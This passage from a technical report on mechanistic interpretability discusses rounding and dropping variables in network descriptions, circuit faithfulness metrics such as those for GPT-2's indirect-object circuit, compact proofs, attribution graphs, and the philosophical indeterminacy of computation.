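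The order matters. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted after relabelling stores those numbers and adds them. Without the relabelling, the program starts with values such as 198, −11 and 483 and updates five variables by formulas with no obvious purpose.

MIPS next looks for discrete values in the hidden states. For example, if a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the differences are multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. In a network that adds two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. The clusters represented two bits, the output digit and the carry, which is the variable missing when we round to tens.

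Once every state has a discrete label, MIPS writes out the rules as tables and searches for the shortest formulas that fit them. For binary addition, it found the method taught in school, where each step adds two digits and the carry from the previous step. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

They tried MIPS on 62 tasks and got a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when it had to write a program from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark left out any task that no recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures were failures of extraction. There were two main causes:

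- Some networks were nearly discrete, but noise or curvature in the hidden states put a few wrong numbers into the table, and no simple formula fitted it.
- Other networks computed with continuous quantities. The tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far failed for this reason.

The second kind of failure suggests that the method's main assumption, that the network already works with a few values, may not hold. Rounding gives an exact program if the assumption is true, but otherwise the few values come from the rounding rather than from the network.

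*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) puts the exact stage before the lossy one, the reverse of most clustering methods. RASP is a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. If we treat a normalising step in each layer as linear, a transformer like GPT-2 translates into a RASP-like program with exactly the same input–output behaviour. This program is long, so the method prunes and simplifies it. The result is often short and readable, though so far only for small models trained on formal problems. An advantage of starting from an exact translation is that any later disagreement with the network must come from the simplification or the linear assumption.

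### Simplified models that fail on new data

A rounded description that matches the network on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues tested this by inserting simplified parts into transformers and comparing the modified models' predictions with the originals'.

The first task was to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The trained transformers were perfect on bracket patterns seen in training, nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. To choose a closing bracket, the second layer has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. It does this with attention, a mechanism that compares a list of numbers for the current position (the query) with a list for each earlier position (the key) and draws most on the positions that match best.

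Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- **Fewer dimensions.** They kept only the directions along which the queries and keys varied most. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns, but it differed considerably on new ones, where the original was still almost always right.
- **Clustering.** They replaced each query and key with the centre of its cluster. The match was again better on familiar patterns than on new patterns or deeper nesting.
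- **All-or-nothing attention.** They made each position draw only on its best match. This agreed well with the original on new patterns, but on deeper nesting the simplified model was slightly more accurate than the original.

A simplification can make a network look better or worse at generalising than it is. With fewer dimensions, the simplified model still captured whether the nesting depth was odd or even but blurred finer differences between depths, so its attention tended to land an even number of positions away from the right bracket. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original network handled.

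The underlying mistake is treating variation as importance. The unit y₄ from the section on testing was active only on the input (10, 10), where it changed the output by 100. A method that keeps whatever varies most would discard y₄ first. If (10, 10) were missing from the data, y₄ would never vary, and even a careful check on that data would find no error from discarding it.

The same problem appeared in larger transformers that predicted the next character in computer code. The models were trained on Java, and the tests included JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified models agreed with the originals less often in the other languages than in Java, and this gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. When Friedman and colleagues reduced one attention head from 64 dimensions to 16, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java but on as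 few as 61% in the other languages. This head seems to help copy earlier words. The gap was smaller for predictions of spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

Not every kind of novelty causes a gap. Java code with deeper nesting caused none, possibly because the surrounding code often indicates which bracket comes next. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but only with the kinds of differences included in that data. The experiments simplified one part of a network at a time, and Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could have larger effects.

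### What an approximation costs in a proof

A proof covers every input, including failures that tests on new data can miss. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to measure explanations. They wrote programs that read a network's weights and compute an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. They also showed that, for any weights, this computed accuracy never exceeds the true one. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the program. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that such proofs can assess the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method.

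The networks were 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They do so by paying much more attention to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to. Here are the average results for four of the proofs:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
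| Bound parts of the network separately, but keep track of a shared variable | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without keeping track of the shared variable | About 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on every sequence gives a perfect guarantee but requires no understanding, so a guarantee means little unless we also know the length of the proof. A good explanation gives a high guarantee from a short proof. To get such a guarantee, the proof assumes that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values. An ordinary ablation instead replaces the unexplained part with a fixed or random value and measures the effect.

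The last two rows show the error that comes from ignoring a relation between parts. Suppose two quantities depend on the same variable, and are 10 and 0 in one case and 0 and 10 in the other. Their sum is always 10, but minimizing each separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because this lets the shared variable take two different values at once. Moving the part that depends on the shared variable into a single term avoids this. In the actual proofs, a version of this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy at about the same length.

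Gross and colleagues also approximated the network's attention scores, which form a table with a row for each query and a column for each key. Nearly all of this table follows one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores whatever the query. The pattern's strength, measured by its singular value, is about 7,800, compared with about 13 for the next strongest pattern. Replacing the table with the strongest pattern alone is a kind of rounding that introduces little error. Across the 151 networks, those whose tables were closer to a single pattern tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length.

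### Why many small errors defeat short proofs

The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out takes time. One way to shorten the proof is to approximate each matrix separately by its main pattern and then combine the results. But Gross and colleagues found that this gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

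Suppose 100 unexplained errors each have a size of 0.01. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 1. If the signs are independent and random, the total is typically about 0.1, because most of the errors cancel. For 10,000 such errors, the worst case is 100 and the typical total is about 1. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for the worst case, and working them out one by one would make the proof long. When the errors also pass through many layers, the worst case can grow in the same way as the bound for L = 2.

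The error from rounding to tens looks large, but one extra variable, the carry, explains all of it. Unstructured errors, or noise, may be tiny, but no short rule describes how they combine. Gross and colleagues suspect that, in many networks, there is no short explanation that people could follow for why such errors don't build up.

If an approximation error does have structure, a short proof can succeed. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add numbers a and b and keep the remainder after dividing by 59. One layer has 512 neurons, and earlier researchers could describe what went in and what came out but not how the neurons produced it. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons act like thin rectangles that approximate the area under a curve. If we replace the sum over neurons with the exact area, the score for a possible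 answer c becomes, apart from a scaling factor:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over a full circle, from −π to π. Each neuron has its own phase φ, its position on the circle, and a group of neurons shares the frequency k. The right side is largest when c is the correct answer. The error comes from the difference between the rectangles and the curve, and the curve's steepness puts an upper bound on that difference. If the neurons are evenly spaced, doubling their number halves this bound. Yip and colleagues could therefore prove a useful limit on the error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The time required grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

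*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs automatically for a larger language model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a program trained to reconstruct activations in many layers from one shared list of features. The proof adds up errors layer by layer, as in the formula with L and ε. The resulting bound is informative within a single layer of neurons, but the accumulated errors still make it worthless for the whole model.

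Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron, and the proof approximates their combined effect by the effect of the strongest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies on average only 30% of the total input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the others raised this to 80% but also raised its reconstruction error by about 20%. In one test on the middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron preserved 10% of the full reconstruction's benefit with an ordinary crosscoder and 63% with a moderate penalty. A strong penalty halved the benefit of the full reconstruction itself, so the description became easier to use in a proof partly because it became less accurate.

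Another option, suggested by Gross and colleagues, is to replace some worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) argues that heuristic arguments of this kind could work even for networks that have no compact explanation people can understand. For the 100 errors above, such an argument could treat the signs as independent and estimate a total of about 0.1. But on some rare input the errors might all have the same sign, which would make the estimate too low by a factor of ten.

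## Selecting variables and dropping steps

Rounding makes the values of variables less precise but keeps all the variables. A description can also drop variables, which Geiger and colleagues call marginalization. This keeps a dropped variable's effect, because its parents become direct parents of its children and the children's rules now include the computation it performed. In ablation, by contrast, a researcher overwrites the variable's value in the network itself to see whether the output changes.

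### Dropping and ablating the same variable

In the network for the larger of two numbers, the output is z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃), where y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). To drop y₃, we put its rule into the rule for z, which becomes ½(y₁ + y₂ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)). The output on (3, 5) is still 5. If we ablate y₃ by setting it to zero, the output falls to 1. Other replacement values give other results:

| Treatment of y₃ in the run on (3, 5) | Amount added to y₁ + y₂ | Output |
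|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Dropped | 8, computed from x₁ + x₂ | 5 |
| Ablated to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Ablated to its mean over whole-number inputs from 1 to 10 | 11 | 6.5 |
| Replaced by its value on (9, 5) | 14 | 8 |

If no chain of parents loops back on itself, dropping a variable never changes the values of the remaining ones, on any input or under any intervention on them. After dropping y₃, we can no longer use the description to answer questions about setting y₃, and the rule for z is longer. If we drop thousands of variables from a large network, the remaining rules may be too long to read unless we can simplify them.

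We can also drop variables outside the network. Geiger and colleagues describe a causal model in which features of a restaurant visit, such as food quality and noise, affect the text of a review, and a network predicts a star rating from that text. Dropping every variable except food quality and the predicted rating leaves one rule for how food quality affects the predicted rating.

Ablation resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, where damage to a brain region may show what the region is for. Geiger and colleagues represent an ablation experiment as a model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the ablation has taken place. Because this model has no variable for what the ablated part represents, the experiment can show that a network uses some information, but not how.

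Selecting variables relies on ablation. A researcher keeps some of the variables and claims that freezing the others at fixed values doesn't change the behaviour. This is safe if the others are constant on the inputs in question or don't affect the output. The fixed values also have to be right. When the second input is larger, y₁ is always 0, so freezing it at 0 changes nothing. But its mean over all the whole-number inputs is 1.65, and freezing it at that value changes the output on (3, 5) from 5 to about 5.8, which makes a unit that contributes nothing to this run appear to matter.

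### A circuit for choosing a name

A circuit is a selection of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that is supposed to account for one behaviour. The most studied example in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, performs indirect object identification, the naming task from the section on relabelling. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary".

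Their circuit contains 26 heads. Its main parts carry out three steps:

1. Duplicate token heads notice at the second "John" that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") make later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The early heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name itself. Changing only the position information in their output weakened the model's preference for the right name at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect.

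Wang and colleagues found the circuit's heads by working backwards from the output. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information about which name it should be. Setting the outputs to zero instead gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the usual average.

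The circuit includes only attention heads. Wang and colleagues kept the layers of ordinary neurons running, and the model failed when they knocked out all but the first. They left the role of these layers to future work.

They judged the circuit by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the other name. F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model M, and F(C) is the average for the circuit C. Their three criteria are:

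- **Faithfulness.** F(C) should be close to F(M). The values were about 3.10 and 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should still behave alike after someone knocks out the same heads in both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- **Minimality.** Every head in the circuit should make a difference, at least once some other heads are gone. Each head passed, although for some the difference was only about 1% of the model's score.

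"Faithfulness" here compares only the outputs of the circuit and the model, so it is a weaker requirement than elsewhere in this report. Completeness is closer to the stronger sense because it also compares the circuit and the model under interventions.

Completeness was the problematic criterion. Knocking out random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But a search for the worst set found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole score. A simpler circuit with fewer heads also did well on faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the model's score, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

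### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected eight of these "backup name mover heads". Four of the eight already behaved much like ordinary name movers before the knockout.

A network with two units shows why backups make selection difficult. The input s is 0 or 1, and the rules are:

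- a = s
- b = ReLU(s − a)
- output = a + b

In ordinary runs, a alone determines the output and b is always 0. If a is set to 0 while s is 1, b becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. Setting b to 0 also leaves the output unchanged. Anyone who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output is always 0 when both are ablated.

Whether b belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Explaining ordinary runs requires only a. Predicting what happens after damage to a, or disabling a behaviour by removing the parts responsible, also requires b. Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, b belongs in the circuit because completeness and minimality both concern knockouts.

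Dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity, can't be the whole explanation for backups. Wang and colleagues suspected it was the cause, but in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that later layers also compensate for ablated ones in language models trained without dropout.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

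In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other methods, varying the replacement values, whether they ablated whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether they treated the positions in a sentence separately. The original score was 87%, but under some methods the circuit scored above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. Ablating connections at specific positions, the method that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well over 100%.

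The circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's average is 98% of the model's. If we instead calculate a percentage for each sentence and then average, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they divided first, with a few sentences scoring tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

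Some of the disagreement arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, and by that test the connection isn't part of the circuit. It is part of the circuit if the ablation sets the value to zero, because that destroys the position information. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but all three found exactly the right circuit when the answer key used the same kind of ablation as the search.

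Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only the choice between names. A researcher would have to use zero ablation to include the mechanism that decides to output a name. The ablation therefore helps determine what a circuit explains, and the circuit's score means little unless we know which ablation produced it.

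### Benchmarks and sparser networks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain networks, aims to make scores comparable. It notes that researchers used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with a task and for finding all the parts that affect it, including harmful ones. For example, GPT-2's circuit for names includes two "negative name mover heads" that lower the score of the right name. A circuit without them might do better at the task than the full model but describe the model less accurately.

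The benchmark starts from the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the behaviour, for example by the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. If f is 0, the circuit recovers nothing, and if f is 1, it matches the network. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which is larger when the circuits perform better. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller when the circuits match the network more closely. A circuit with f = 1.2 therefore raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.2 in the second. Using many sizes also prevents a method from scoring well only because one cut-off happens to suit it.

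All the tests replace activations with those from a fixed alternative input, and Mueller and colleagues accept that this input largely defines the task. The best methods estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which components to switch off. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped. The benchmark and the competition make methods easier to compare, but the results still depend on the alternative inputs.

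Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the networks instead, training small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, a program then searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the network was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

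One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and lead the model to choose the wrong number of brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than another high score on the inputs used to find it.

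Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. They also tried training a sparse model to imitate an ordinary model's activations layer by layer, but the results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. One weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining its role in one circuit doesn't explain the weight.

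### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic developed a method for ordinary language models that describes one run at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method builds an attribution graph, a diagram of how parts of the input contributed to a particular output:

1. The researchers train a program called a cross-layer transcoder. It imitates the model's layers of neurons using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas.
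2. They put the transcoder in place of those layers, which gives a replacement model. With their largest transcoder for a small research model, it agreed with the original's top prediction about half the time.
3. For one particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original run and add a correction wherever the transcoder was wrong. The replacement model now reproduces the original run exactly.
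4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the corrections and the possible outputs. Since the attention patterns are fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and each connection shows one contribution to it.
5. They prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
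6. They group features with similar meanings by hand, for example several features related to Texas.

The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no incoming connections because the method doesn't explain how the model computed them. A useless transcoder with large enough corrections would match just as well, so the exact match in the third step is not evidence that the features are right.

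Two scores measure how much of the graph passes through error nodes. The first is the share of the input to nodes that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. The second is the share of influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than error nodes. The second score can be much lower. If errors supply 20% of the input at each of three steps, only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence traces back to the tokens.

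Copying the attention patterns also means the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues extended the method to show this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025).

A graph becomes more convincing when someone tests it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a route from "Dallas" through Texas features to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". But they estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes.

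Gao and colleagues object that such circuits may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanisms. Tests like the one with California address this objection for particular features, but not for what the error nodes and pruning leave out.

### When several steps become one

Dropping can also remove whole steps. Bubble sort, an example from Geiger and colleagues, puts a list in order by repeatedly passing through it, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. On (4, 2, 3, 1), the first pass makes three swaps:

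(4, 2, 3, 1) → (2, 4, 3, 1) → (2, 3, 4, 1) → (2, 3, 1, 4)

If we drop the individual comparisons, we get one step per pass:

(4, 2, 3, 1) → (2, 3, 1, 4) → (2, 1, 3, 4) → (1, 2, 3, 4)

The rule for a pass no longer includes swaps. Each place except the last gets either the largest number up to that place or the number in the next place, whichever is smaller. The last place gets the largest number of all. If we drop the passes too, only the step from the unsorted list to the sorted one remains.

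The commuting condition compares one step of the network with one step of the description, so it doesn't cover this case. If every step of the description corresponds to exactly k steps of the network, there is an easy remedy:

τ(fᵏ(v)) = g(τ(v))

Here fᵏ means k steps of the network, and g is one step of the description. Every grouping that is safe for single steps is also safe for k steps, but the reverse is not true. For the counter that runs from 0 to 5 and starts again, the grouping into "zero" and "not zero" is unsafe for single steps. If we look only at every sixth step, however, the counter is always back where it started, so any grouping is safe. A description can therefore become correct by skipping the steps where it would have been wrong.

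Often the number of steps varies, or we want to compare the two systems at every moment. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport dealt with such cases for computer programs in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1991). Their solution depends on stuttering, where the coarser system may stay in the same state while the finer one moves.

Suppose a clock shows hours and minutes, and a description of it gives only the hour. When the clock moves from 3:20 to 3:21, the hour stays at 3, but when it moves from 3:59 to 4:00, the hour becomes 4. The single-step condition fails because hour 3 has two different successors. With stuttering, the first move corresponds to no change in the description and the second to one step.

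A refinement mapping translates the finer system's states into the coarser system's states and meets four conditions:

- It preserves whatever an outside observer can see.
- It translates starting states into starting states.
- It translates every step into either a permitted step of the coarser system or no change.
- It preserves any requirement that something must eventually happen.

Without the last condition, a clock stuck at 3:20 for ever would count as a correct hour clock that happened to stutter for ever.

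Such a mapping may need information that the finer system has already lost. Suppose we want to map each state in a bubble-sort pass to the list as it was when the pass began. If the list is (2, 4, 3, 1) after the first comparison, it could have started as (4, 2, 3, 1) or as (2, 4, 3, 1). Abadi and Lamport allow adding a "history variable", which records the past without affecting the run, and a "prophecy variable", which does the same for the future. They proved that, under some technical conditions, these additions guarantee that a mapping exists whenever one system correctly implements another. If we use a history variable to describe a neural network, the network itself may no longer contain the recorded information.

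Refinement mappings also concern only how systems behave without intervention. A causal claim about a network requires the equation with τ and ω to hold as well, at least for interventions at the points where the two descriptions correspond.

The coarser description doesn't cover what happens between those points. Suppose someone blocks the swap of 4 and 3 during the first pass. The list is then (2, 4, 3, 1) before the last comparison and (2, 4, 1, 3) after it. The rule for a whole pass always puts the largest number last, so it can't produce the second list, and it has no variable for the blocked swap. The rule is still correct about normal passes and about changes to the list between passes.

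If we drop every step, we can no longer ask about interventions between the input and the output. Only the function from input to output remains, and it is the same for bubble sort and every other correct sorting algorithm.

### Restricting the inputs

We can also select which inputs a description covers, and this often makes other selections possible. If the first input to the small network is always at least as large as the second, we can leave out y₂, and "the network returns its first input" is a correct functional description. That description is wrong when the second input is larger, as in (3, 5).

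The narrower the set of inputs, the more variables are constant and the smaller a circuit can be. With a single input, every variable equals its own average, so replacing them all with their averages changes nothing and an empty circuit gets a perfect score. For a similar reason, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. In the task's own sentences one name always appears twice, so averaging over them would have preserved the repetition that the circuit was supposed to detect.

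"Interpretability in the Wild" built the task's sentences from 15 templates, and the circuit explains less outside them. The circuit relies on detecting which name appears twice, so the researchers added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. In their example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and then John gives someone the milk. With the added sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the longer text was not the cause. The researchers used the circuit to devise this test, but the circuit doesn't fully explain the result. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original sentences did not contain.

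Even within one task, an average can include both successes and failures. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if the right name scored higher than the other name, which happened 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found that GPT-2 small was right on only 79.7% of the paper's prompts, and uses the task partly because the model gets some of them wrong. A circuit that explains the average preference between two names does not necessarily explain why the model fails on a particular prompt.

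A circuit that passes its tests on a random sample of sentences from certain templates should work about as well on other sentences from those templates. We can't infer that the network uses the same circuit for other kinds of sentence, that the omitted parts are useless elsewhere, or that the selected parts have no other role. In Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

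## When several descriptions fit the same network

More than one description of a network can pass the same test. For example, the 26-head circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 small and a simpler circuit both scored close to the full model. Two such descriptions can both be right if they differ only in how much detail they keep, but they may be competing explanations if each keeps something that the other leaves out.

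### Finer, coarser or neither

Suppose α and β are two abstraction maps for the same network. α is at least as fine as β if there is a rule h such that, for every state v:

β(v) = h(α(v))

If α is at least as fine as β, anyone who has α's description can work out β's without looking at the network again. For example, in the network that computes the larger of two numbers, the pair of gap and sum is finer than the output, because adding the gap to the sum and halving the result gives the output. If α and β are each at least as fine as the other, they contain the same information and are relabellings of each other.

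Two descriptions can fit the same network without either being finer than the other. For the counter that runs from 0 to 5 and starts again, one description records whether the number is even, and another records its remainder after division by 3. The numbers 0 and 2 are both even but have different remainders, while 0 and 3 have the same remainder but only 0 is even. So we can't compute either description from the other. They don't conflict, and together they determine the number exactly. For example, an even number with remainder 1 must be 4.

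The same holds for any two safe groupings of a system's states. In each grouping, the current class determines the next one, so the current pair of classes determines the next pair. The pair is therefore a safe description at least as fine as both groupings, and the two groupings' predictions can't contradict each other.

Descriptions of the same network conflict only when we add a further claim, such as one about how the network gets its answer. The hidden layer of the small network contains both the gap between the inputs and the result of comparing them, and neither can be computed from the other. The two algorithms for finding the larger number conflicted only because each was paired with the claim that its own variable determines the output. The swaps then showed that the result of the comparison does not determine the output.

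### A device that is both an AND gate and an OR gate

Sometimes no test of this kind can decide between descriptions. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) adapts the philosopher Oron Shagrir's example of an electrical device with two inputs and one output. Each can be low (1–3 volts), middle (3–5 volts) or high (6–10 volts). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case.

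To describe the device with only 0 and 1, we have to group the middle range with one of the others:

| Inputs | Output | Middle grouped with low | Middle grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| Low, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Middle, high | Middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
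| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If middle counts as low, the device is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If middle counts as high, it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. Both groupings are safe. Grouping low with high is not safe, because two low inputs give a low output but a low and a high input give a middle one. Neither safe grouping can be computed from the other, and the description with three ranges is finer than both.

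An even simpler gate has only two ranges, and its output is high only if both inputs are high. It is an AND gate if high means 1, and an OR gate if high means 0. Here, swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one description into the other. Most functions are ambiguous in this way. Only 4 of the 16 functions of two yes-or-no inputs stay the same when we swap 0 and 1 throughout, and with five inputs only one function in 65,536 does. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue that philosophers have confused two separate problems, only one of which concerns how we group physical states and match them with abstract ones.

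Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call a computation indeterminate if a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it is actually computing. As Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, explains, this is a worry because computational explanation seems to require a single description at a time. Philosophers have given several replies:

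- **What the states represent decides.** Suppose the device moves an arm whenever at least one of two sensors is active. If 1 means "active" for the inputs and "move" for the output, the device is an OR gate. Shagrir favours a view of this kind, and in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir argues that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meanings, which the states of stomachs and hurricanes lack. Fresco and colleagues object that this requires a theory of representation, and philosophers don't agree on one.
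- **The physical details decide.** Joe Dewhurst identifies a computation by the actual voltages. But then two AND gates that work at different voltages compute different functions, and so do an electrical and a hydraulic AND gate.
- **The choice of labels decides.** Curtis-Trudel argues that a system has a unique computational identity once the context has fixed how to label its states. A different context can fix different labels.
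- **Nothing about the device itself decides.** Fresco and colleagues accept the indeterminacy and ask scientists who prefer one description to give a reason from outside the device. They don't think it is enough to say that the device computes "AND or OR", because this would end the investigation too early.

The philosopher Frances Egan regards the meaning of a state as a mere gloss on the computation. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she reports Shagrir's objection that if meaning helps determine whether a system computes AND or OR, the choice of computation is also partly a gloss.

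Looking outside the device can help a great deal. Fresco and colleagues describe a box that outputs the sum of its two inputs. Given 2 and 3, it outputs 5. But 2, 3 and 5 are also the base-10 logarithms of 100, 1,000 and 100,000, so the box may be multiplying 100 by 1,000. Only the surrounding system can show whether the numbers are logarithms. They argue that the same question arises for a neuron that helps locusts escape approaching objects.

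Inside a neural network, the surrounding system includes the next layer. Suppose a unit behaved like Shagrir's device and the next layer used only ReLU(voltage − 5). Low and middle voltages would then both become 0, so nothing later in the network could depend on the OR grouping. That is a reason to prefer the AND description for this unit. Looking at the next layer doesn't help with the network's final output, because no layer follows it.

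### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria for explaining a network allow only one explanation. They fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of explanation, so the candidates could not differ merely in purpose or level of detail. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they gave different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

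Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units, which they trained to compute XOR. This function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for a program to list every possible circuit. They tried two strategies for explaining the network.

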